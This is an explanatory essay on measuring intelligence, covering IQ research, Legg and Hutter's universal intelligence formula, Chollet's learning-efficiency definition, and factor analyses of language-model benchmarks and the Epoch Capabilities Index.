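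The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, gives the SAT to children of about 12. The test is hard enough at that age to distinguish able children from exceptionally able ones. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) followed 1,586 participants in the top 1% of ability for more than 25 years. Those with higher mathematics scores as children were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults, even among people with the same level of degree.

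These findings are strong evidence against a ceiling at an IQ of 120 or 130, at least in science and technology. They are weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because the researchers sorted the participants by mathematics scores alone. Early success may also have brought the highest scorers better teaching and more encouragement.

### Rational thinking and creativity

Keith Stanovich and Richard West argue that IQ tests miss much of what people mean by good thinking. People who can reason well may still not do it, because they accept the first answer that comes to mind or look only for evidence that supports their own side. Stanovich calls a marked gap between intelligence and rationality "dysrationalia".

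In *On the Failure of Cognitive Ability to Predict Myside and One-Sided Thinking Biases* (2008), Stanovich and West asked American students whether to ban a car that was unusually dangerous to people in other cars. The students were more willing to ban a German car from American roads than to accept that Germany should ban an equally dangerous American car. Students with higher SAT scores showed this bias about as much as those with lower scores. The students' narrow range of ability probably doesn't explain why the relation was close to zero.

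Other kinds of rational thinking depend more on cognitive ability. Performance on many tasks involving probability or logic correlates modestly with intelligence test scores. In *The Rationality Quotient* (2016), Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak combined many such tasks into one long test, and its total score correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7, not far below the typical correlation between two IQ tests. IQ therefore predicts overall performance on rational thinking tasks fairly well, though it is a poor guide to whether people will judge their own side fairly.

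Creativity is less closely related to IQ. According to one hypothesis, intelligence is necessary for creativity but not sufficient, and stops helping above a score of about 120. *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance* describes the evidence as mixed. If creativity is measured by patents and publications, the careers of the precocious children count against this hypothesis, but patents and publications also require years of technical training. Tests in which people list unusual uses for a brick measure something different, so a threshold could exist for one measure of creativity and not the other.

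### Sternberg's and Gardner's alternatives

Robert Sternberg proposed in the 1980s that intelligence has analytic, creative and practical parts, and that conventional tests mostly measure the analytic part. *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (1985), a Brazilian study by Terezinha Carraher and colleagues, illustrates the practical part. The researchers posed as customers and asked five young market sellers to calculate prices. The children got 98% of the answers right, but only 37% when they were later given the same kinds of calculation as written sums. An ordinary arithmetic test would have badly underestimated their ability to calculate, though the study doesn't show that practical skill is a separate ability on which people differ consistently.

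Sternberg therefore built tests of all three parts. He and his colleagues reported that adding these tests to SAT scores and school grades improved predictions of university grades. But *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* describes Nathan Brody's reanalysis of data from an earlier version of the tests, which found that the three supposedly distinct abilities correlated highly with one another and with an established test of reasoning. The analytic test predicted creative outcomes as well as the creative test did, and predicted practical outcomes better than the practical test did. Together, the tests added little to what g already predicted.

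Sternberg blamed the high correlations between his tests on their similar format. That could explain why people who did well on one did well on the others, but not why the practical test was worse than the analytic one at predicting practical success. Practical intelligence may still exist, but Sternberg's test is weak evidence for it.

Howard Gardner went further in his 1983 book *Frames of Mind*, which proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for recognizing and classifying things in nature. He relied on evidence that brain damage can destroy one ability and spare others, and on people with one extraordinary talent but otherwise ordinary or poor abilities. These cases suggest that the abilities use partly separate systems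 in the brain. But as with Jensen's patients, abilities that can be damaged separately can still correlate highly among people in general.

In *Beyond g*, Visser, Ashton and Vernon (2006) tested 200 adults on two tasks for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. Most of the tasks that involved reasoning or language loaded substantially on g, the general factor of intelligence, while the physical tasks had low loadings. So several of Gardner's intelligences are related to what IQ tests measure, but an IQ score leaves out others that are largely separate from it, such as the skill of dancers.

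### Gould's charge of reification

Gould's deeper objection was that IQ researchers reify intelligence, or treat a mathematical abstraction as a real thing in the head. In *Curveball*, he points out that a general factor (g) and a set of separate abilities can describe the same test scores equally well. He argues that g can't have inherent reality if it appears in one description and disappears in another.

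The argument shows that factor analysis alone is not enough to infer a single mental capacity. But under either description, the tests still correlate and an IQ score predicts grades equally well.

Gottfredson replies that g is more than a product of factor analysis, citing evidence from genetics, the brain and the structure of work. In her own research, which compared jobs instead of people, she found that the mental demands of occupations differ mainly in how complex the tasks are, and that higher g is a greater advantage in more complex tasks, especially when people have to do them without help. This is good evidence that g scores reflect something important outside the testing room. It doesn't show that g is one thing, since complex work might draw on many separate abilities at once. Gottfredson herself accepts that a test can predict outcomes even if what it measures didn't cause them.

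## Can one scale rank humans, animals and machines?

An IQ score shows where a person ranks among people of the same age, so it has no clear meaning for a crow or a computer program. Yet people routinely rank humans above chimpanzees, and forecasters draw graphs in which machine intelligence rises past the human level. Such comparisons need either a scale that covers very different kinds of mind or a way to compare them without one.

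### Why IQ scores don't carry over

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests, but deny that this shows human-level general intelligence. People who do well on IQ puzzles tend to do well on many other mental tasks, but we can't assume that the same correlations hold for programs.

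In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, gives the example of ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. Its programmer had worked out how to solve such puzzles and written the method into the code, so the intelligence behind the answers was the programmer's.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out a further problem with animal tests: rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell, so a rat's score depends on which sense the test uses. Experimenters also can't explain the task to a rat. They have to reward the right behaviour, and a low score may only mean the rat never worked out what they wanted. It is also unclear what outcome an animal test should predict. Number of offspring would be a poor standard, because bacteria might then rank as the most intelligent life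 on Earth.

Ranking machines only against other machines wouldn't help much, because an old program's score would drop whenever a better program came out, even though the old one was as capable as before.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted an absolute measure instead. They condensed dozens of published definitions into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The rewards, which are numbers between 0 and 1, define the agent's goal.

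In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent should notice after a while and change its guess.

To get a single number, Legg and Hutter add up the agent's results in every environment:

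Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- The environments μ are all those that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance. There are infinitely many.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter require that no environment pays out more than 1 in total.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
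- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

This measure is called Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a very short program can print it. A long string of coin tosses is complex, because usually no program much shorter than the string can print it.

Giving simple environments more weight is meant to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. If an IQ test includes the question "What comes after 2, 4, 6, 8?", the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its next value is 58. The answer 10 counts as correct only because the pattern behind it is simpler. A complex environment can still be trivially easy, because it could have very elaborate workings but give the full reward whatever the agent did.

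A toy version with only two environments shows how the formula works. In one, the agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time, and the other is chess. The program lengths are unrealistically short to keep the arithmetic simple, and the expected rewards are invented.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Simple learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
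| Alternating buttons | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The simple learner scores almost twice as high as the chess program. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. They rank the basic program higher because it can exploit regularities in many environments. They aren't sure that humans would score very highly, since much of the brain is specialized for information from the human senses.

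No one can calculate the full sum, because no program can work out Kolmogorov complexity in every case. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and hope that researchers will approximate it by testing agents in a sample of environments. They point to an existing test based on a similar principle. People continue letter sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and the complexity of the pattern sets the difficulty. The test requires no interaction with an environment, so it covers only part of their definition.

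### The weights depend on the computer

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a program that describes chess could be very short. Complexity therefore depends on the choice of reference machine, an idealized general-purpose computer that runs the programs.

If a different reference machine needed 4 bits for the alternating buttons and 2 bits for chess, the two weights in the toy version would swap. The simple learner's total would then be 0.10 and the chess program's 0.24, reversing their ranking. Nothing about the two agents determines which machine is right, and the choice of weights in any composite index has the same problem.

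Mathematicians have a partial answer to this. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other given a translation program, so changing the machine changes something's complexity, the length of its shortest program, by no more than the length of the translation program. That change is relatively small if the shortest program is a million bits long and the translation program is a thousand. But a change of only 10 bits alters an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, and a few bits matter most for the environments with the shortest programs, which also contribute most to the total.

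Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change rankings, but they expected it to make little difference to highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some such restriction the effect can be almost as large as possible.

Leike and Hutter's proof uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. AIXI considers every environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter imagine an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. AIXI now scores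 at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. A similar choice of reference machine can bring any computable agent, even one that does nothing, as close to the top score as one likes.

These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to allow only machines that need short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Measures based on common programming languages might well rank most of the agents we care about similarly. That would be useful, but it would reflect what human programmers find convenient, so the measure wouldn't be as free of human bias as Legg and Hutter hoped.

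Comparing agents by dominance, without weights, doesn't solve the problem either. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Whenever two agents would act differently in the same situation, some environment rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's. One agent can dominate another only within a narrower range of environments, which someone has to choose.

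### What "no free lunch" means

Some critics argue that universal intelligence is impossible because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, any two optimization methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally.

For example, suppose someone sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. A player who always guesses that the second digit will repeat is right for four of the eight possible strings, and so is a player who always guesses that it will change. The two strategies do equally well if all eight strings are equally likely, but the first does better if strings that end in a repeated digit are more common.

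The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a person and a random number generator are equally intelligent in our world, where some patterns are much more common than others. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight environments equally. Chollet similarly notes that the laws of physics make our universe a specialized environment. But the theorem does rule out a ranking that makes no assumptions about which problems are more common or more important. Legg and Hutter assume that simpler environments should get more weight, and which environments count as simple depends on the reference machine.

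### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet objects to most tests of AI mainly because they measure skill. Developers can reach any level of skill at a given task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. With enough recorded examples, a program could play almost any video game well by looking up the most similar past situation and copying the right action, but it would be no better prepared for a different game. Legg and Hutter wouldn't mind if an agent were an enormous look-up table, as long as it succeeded in a wide range of environments.

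Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new situations differ from earlier ones. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 100 rounds and the other after 100,000. The first is more intelligent by his definition. Legg and Hutter's measure could also score the first program higher, because slow learners miss rewards, but their measure doesn't adjust for how much an agent knew before it started.

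Defining intelligence as learning efficiency matches some everyday judgements. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes that people usually call children gifted for learning fast, not for knowing a lot. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is clearly a sign of intelligence, but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive idea. An experienced doctor who is slow to learn new things may still be much better than a bright student at diagnosing patients, and many people would count that as intelligence too.

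To compare humans and machines fairly, Chollet designed a set of abstract puzzles called ARC. They assume only knowledge that he thinks people are born with, such as the idea that objects don't suddenly vanish, an understanding of small numbers, and basic geometry. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test like this may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

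Chollet doesn't claim that his definition provides a universal scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. If we tested many people on running, swimming and sit-ups, their results would probably all correlate, and we could extract a general factor of fitness. But even the fittest person couldn't survive on the surface of Venus. In his view, human intellect is also more specialized than it looks. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules at finding the longest. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions and, less well, in three, but not in four.

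Chollet's formal definition includes a value for each level of skill at each task, and he says these values are subjective. For example, someone measuring humanlike intelligence would give no value to tasks unrelated to human life. He rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale and recommends measuring AI against human abilities. His definition separates learning from knowledge better than theirs does, but someone must still decide how much each task matters.

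### The case against any single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. He challenged readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, but nobody has evidence for a correct order. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but its mind is weaker than ours in other ways.

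Kelly also points out that all living species have been evolving for equally long, so evolution isn't a ladder with humans at the top. This is true, but species still differ greatly in weight, so their equal time evolving doesn't show that they are equally intelligent or that their intelligence can't be compared.

He also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so no mind can be best at everything. This is more convincing for minds with similar resources. A student with ten hours to revise has to choose between history and physics, but a student with a hundred hours can do better at both. Similarly, a machine with far more memory and computing power than a brain might do better than a person at every task a person can do, even if specialized machines beat it at each one.

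Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they argue that there are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and that any way of sorting them into types and weighting them would be arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 and an equally plausible model a very different score.

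Even the list of abilities to measure is open to dispute. Recognizing objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear that this skill belongs in the same total as solving verbal puzzles. If we leave it out, we ignore a large part of what human minds do.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns we don't see in people. For example, changes to an image that no human would notice can make a program misidentify what is in it. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that humans fall for optical illusions, yet nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. Neither one absurd mistake nor one brilliant performance therefore shows whether a system is intelligent overall.

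Their argument is strong against the idea that there is one correct scale, but weaker against using a scale as a summary, because, as they accept, how much information a single number loses depends on how weakly the abilities correlate. Finding out how strongly abilities correlate in machines requires data, not just philosophical argument.

### Comparing sizes without one measure of size

The best-known reply to arguments like Kelly's is a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), in which Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues pretend to prove that machines can never be larger than humans. One of their arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or even the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. They conclude that any future machine will be larger than humans on some of these measures and smaller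 on others.

The conclusion is absurd, since a cargo ship is larger than a person by any ordinary measure. The parody shows that having many possible measures doesn't make a comparison meaningless. But size is an easy case, because making an object taller and wider usually makes it heavier too. Kelly and his critics disagree about whether mental abilities increase together this way in very different minds. In a footnote, Garfinkel and colleagues joke that lamp posts exceed human size in "narrow dimensions". This is a harder case, because a lamp post is taller than a person but much thinner, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

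Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, don't rely on a single scale either. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the book's website, answers "No". It adds that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans are far ahead of chimpanzees and have been to the moon. According to the page, a similar gap could open up between AI and humans. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks superhuman AI is impossible because intelligence has many dimensions. It gives no reason to expect such a gap, but the page claims only that one could appear.

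The blogger Scott Alexander argued in a 2023 essay, *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned the Bitter Lesson*, that claims about more intelligent machines make sense even if intelligence exists only in the fuzzy way that ordinary concepts do. This seems right when one mind is far more intelligent than another. A fuzzy concept helps much less when two minds have very different strengths.

Humans don't outperform squirrels on every mental test, because squirrels are better at remembering acorns. But suppose humans scored 90 out of 100 on nine other tests and 20 on acorn memory, while squirrels scored 10 on the nine and 80 on acorn memory. Squirrels would have the higher total only if acorn memory had more than 57% of the weight, compared with 10% if all ten tests were weighted equally. People who disagree about the exact weights can therefore still agree that humans rank higher overall.

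Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow comparisons like this, accepting that chess machines are narrower than humans on "almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They might object that people choose the plausible metrics to suit themselves, and that squirrels would choose differently. That is a fair objection to ranking minds in an absolute sense, but it matters less if the question is whether a machine could do a person's job, because the job determines which tasks count.

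### Which claims need a complete ranking?

Much of this disagreement comes from treating different claims as if they all needed the same kind of scale.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| This system beats people at every task on a list | A comparison on each task, without weights |
| This system beats people at most tasks | A way of counting tasks |
| This system is as intelligent as a person overall | A way of trading one ability against another |
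| Machine intelligence doubles every two years | A ratio scale |

The first claim needs only a partial order. It can describe very large differences, because each task has its own units. A system might take an hour to prove a theorem that takes a mathematician a month, and nobody has to convert that difference into units of intelligence. The claim can still be wrong if the list leaves out something important.

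Many definitions of superintelligence are close to this first claim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Applying "virtually all" requires some counting of domains, but a system far ahead in nearly all of them would still meet the definition under most ways of dividing them up.

Whether a system beats people at "most" tasks depends on how the tasks are divided. A system that beats people at six tasks out of ten wins at most of them. But if two of the four tasks it lost are each split into five smaller ones, and it loses all of those too, it wins at only six out of 18.

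The last claim, that intelligence is growing exponentially, requires the most. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that it depends on first putting intelligences in order, but an order isn't enough. If three successive systems are only ranked 1, 2 and 3, relabelling them 2, 4 and 8 would preserve the order and make the growth look exponential. A forecaster can avoid the problem by describing growth in something with real units, such as the cost of completing a particular task.

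The idea that AI must reach human level before it passes it also depends on a complete ranking. On a single scale, a system that improves smoothly from below humans to above them has to equal them at some point. With a partial order, it doesn't have to. A program might already be better than people at arithmetic but worse at conversation, so that neither ranks above the other. If its conversation improves until it is better at that too, it beats people at both tasks, but at no point did it have the same abilities as a person. A system may therefore come to beat people at everything on a list without ever having been at human level.

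## Do AI systems differ along one dimension of ability?

A single number leaves out less about AI systems the more strongly their abilities correlate. Researchers can measure this correlation by treating each AI model as a test-taker and each benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score) as a test. They then apply the factor analysis that psychologists use on people's scores, to see whether models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at history.

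### A stronger general factor than in people

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) started with results for 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near-copies, and removing the most similar ones left 591. The 12 tests covered mathematics, everyday reasoning, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests given to people. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with the 40 to 50% the paper reports for people.

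Better measurement explains part of the difference. A benchmark can have thousands of questions, and a model doesn't get tired, so random error weakens the correlations less. But the six shortest tests, with no more than 52 questions each, still correlated at 0.63 on average. The tests were also narrower than a good IQ battery, since none covered spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed.

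Even so, a single factor fitted the scores poorly. Ilić and Gignac had expected four broad abilities below a general factor, as in the hierarchies psychologists use for people, but that model also failed. They got an acceptable fit only when they used two factors, one of them for knowledge and reading, and added three links between pairs of similar tests.

Later studies found even larger general factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance, with every loading above 0.76. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. That figure is the largest share of the variance that any one weighted sum of the scores can explain, and with five benchmarks it would be at least 20% even if the scores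 were unrelated.

Benchmarks that consist mostly of text can make models look more one-dimensional than they are. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten recent models versions of three tests that psychologists use to study specific mental abilities. The models' average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but their accuracy on one of the three, a set of pattern puzzles shown as pictures, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. With so few models, neither figure is precise. In another of the tests, which involves searching boxes for hidden tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.63 in one version that showed the boxes as an image and 0.99 when the image came with text that added no new information. People did about equally well in either format.

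### Newer models, larger models and shared training

If psychologists tested children aged 5 to 15 together, vocabulary would correlate with arithmetic, and both would correlate with shoe size, because all three increase with age. IQ tests avoid this by comparing people of the same age. Most studies of AI models don't adjust for release date, even though newer models are usually better at everything.

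According to Krakauer, release date alone accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on each of his five benchmarks. If it accounted for 60% on all five, and the remaining variation were unrelated across benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks would correlate at 0.6, and the best weighted sum of the five scores would account for 68% of their variance. Yet among models released on the same day, the scores would be uncorrelated, so there would be no general factor.

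Krakauer checked for this by subtracting a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark's scores. The general factor then accounted for 77% of the remaining variance, down from 90%, and all the correlations stayed positive. So the general factor isn't only an effect of progress over time. The 77% may be somewhat too high, because a straight line doesn't remove the whole trend if progress sped up or slowed down.

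Size has a similar effect. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. In Ilić and Gignac's data, this number correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and the gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between puzzles was 0.64, and fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted.

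Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is a proxy for size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the puzzles shared. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But this model also transforms the scores to stretch out differences near the top and bottom of the range. When Kearns transformed the scores and left size out, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, so the transformation seems to have split the general factor, with little effect from size. The model's factors can also correlate, and a higher-level general factor could still explain those correlations. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence, and it suggests that size explains some of the correlation but not most of it.

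It isn't clear that researchers should remove the effect of size. If larger models do better on every task because they are larger, size is a cause of their general ability and not a distortion. Developers can test this by varying a model's size, an experiment nobody can run on human brains. Ilić and Gignac cite a 2023 study of Google's PaLM 2, in which researchers varied the model from about 4 billion to 16 billion parameters and tested each version on 27 benchmarks. Performance improved with size, though the improvement wasn't linear on every test. AI models therefore have at least one known common cause of good performance, while researchers have found no single property of the brain that explains g. But a common cause doesn't have to produce a single ability, because a larger model might just have room for more separate skills.

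Other explanations are harder to rule out. Krakauer notes that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and try to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks. Collecting more text gives a company more material on both chemistry and history, and companies that prepare their models for one famous benchmark probably prepare them for others. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. Adjusting for date or size does not completely remove any of these effects. Ilić and Gignac therefore leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has been taught.

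### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor grew stronger and then weakened as developers began to specialize. He grouped the models into four periods and analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks that test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
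| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. These models plausibly gained more in competition mathematics than in general knowledge, which would weaken the correlations. But the 64% comes from only four models, so it is very weak evidence. In Krakauer's own checks, randomly shuffled scores from seven models produced a share of 64% or more about one time in 20, and this would happen more often with four. He accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor.

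A better comparison is between the two middle periods, which each include five benchmarks and seven models. The share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes the fall to real differences in design, because each period was too short for much of a trend over time. However, average performance also rose, from 59% to 80%. As models approach the maximum on a benchmark, their scores vary less, and correlations weaken even if the relationship between abilities hasn't changed. Correlations between people's test scores weaken in the same way when the people tested differ little in ability.

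Krakauer also infers that models gain in one skill at the expense of another. After he removed the general factor from the five-benchmark data, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven of them were negative. But the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the general factor, so removing it amounts to subtracting each model's own average from its scores. A model that is above its average on some benchmarks then has to be below it on others. With five equally variable benchmarks, the remaining correlations must average −0.25, whether or not there are any trade-offs. The negative average is therefore not evidence of trade-offs, though the pattern of individual correlations could still be informative.

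### General performance without general intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators can measure how well a model performs on average across the tasks people care about, and how its success changes as tasks get harder, without assuming any underlying intelligence. They point out that models that score higher on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't always score higher on LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers and choose the one they prefer.

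Their proposal avoids treating a summary as a hidden cause, but it still requires a choice of weights. An average across tasks depends on assumptions about how common each task is, so two people with different jobs could rank the same models differently.

They also suggest measuring generality by how tightly a model's successes are concentrated along a scale of difficulty. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none above it has a generality of about 3.5 by their formula. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 2 scores only 1.2, although it can do everything the first model can and more. The formula may capture how predictable a model's failures are, but on its own it is a poor guide to which model is more capable.

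### Comparing models that took different tests

Factor analysis works best when every model has taken every test, but benchmarks don't stay useful long enough for that. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score close to the maximum and the benchmark can no longer separate them. Early models therefore have no results on recent benchmarks, and developers stop running recent models on old ones.

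The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) attempts to solve this problem. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, builds it from nearly 40 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index uses item response theory, the approach behind the Rasch model, but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It jointly estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, and allows some benchmarks to separate models more sharply than others.

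Suppose an old model has been tested only on benchmark X, a new model only on benchmark Z, and a third model on both. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the Rasch curve applies to both benchmarks.

| Model | Score on X | Score on Z | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Linking | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| New | Not tested | 73% | 3 |

A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so X has a difficulty of 0. The linking model scored 88% on X, which puts its capability at 2. It scored 50% on Z, so Z has a difficulty of 2. The new model scored 73% on Z, which puts its capability at 3, although it and the old model were not tested on the same benchmark.

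This works only if X and Z measure the same ability. Suppose the questions from X had leaked into the linking model's training data, and that without the leak it would have scored 73%. Without the leak, its capability would be 1, the difficulty of Z would be 1, and the new model would be at 2. The leak would therefore have added one unit to the apparent progress of every model compared through this link. With many benchmarks and linking models, such errors partly cancel, unless they all go in the same direction.

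A single scale fits less well when people are included. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for AI models, so no single difficulty rating can be right for both. It therefore tries a version of the index with four abilities instead of one. It also cites an analysis by Epoch AI that found a second dimension in AI models' scores and called it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

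### What a point on the index means

In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, scores 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the estimated gap between those two models. Epoch AI could equally have chosen 0 and 100, so ratios of ECI scores mean no more than ratios of IQ scores.

Benchmark scores help illustrate what a gap in ECI points means. A version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of about 142 scores 19% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while a version of GPT-5 nano about three points lower scores 8%. A three-point gap elsewhere on the scale would correspond to different gains on different benchmarks.

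Epoch AI uses the index to study the speed of progress, and reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This comparison requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the intervals come from the assumptions of the statistical model, as they do for IQ.

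The algebra of the Rasch model supports this objection. If we relabel ability as A = e^a and difficulty as D = e^d, the chance of success, e^(a−d) / (1 + e^(a−d)), becomes A / (A + D). Three models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 on the first scale have abilities of 1, 2.7 and 7.4 on the second, so progress that looks steady on the first scale looks like exponential growth on the second. Because both versions predict exactly the same scores, no benchmark result could show which scale is right.

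A sudden change of pace is less vulnerable to this objection. If progress doubled in speed on one day, it would still double on any smoothly relabelled scale, because the relabelling stretches the scale by the same amount just before and just after. A gradual acceleration could disappear under such a relabelling. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for a single breaking point but acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous.

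The forum post also raises the possibility that the acceleration comes from the benchmarks. People choose and design benchmarks with current models in mind, and developers then try to score well on them. If developers became better at scoring well on benchmarks in 2024, several measures would have shown an acceleration at once, and their agreement would be weak evidence that models had become more capable in general.

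### One model, several scores

These analyses all take benchmark scores as given, but a score can depend heavily on how evaluators run the test. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles, places a system in unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions) and 99.9% with another.

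The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The higher one comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long task. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models. The higher score may be more relevant to someone who wants to know what the model can do with the best available support. Krakauer makes a similar point about tools, comparing a benchmark where they are forbidden to an intelligence test where a literate person may not write anything down.

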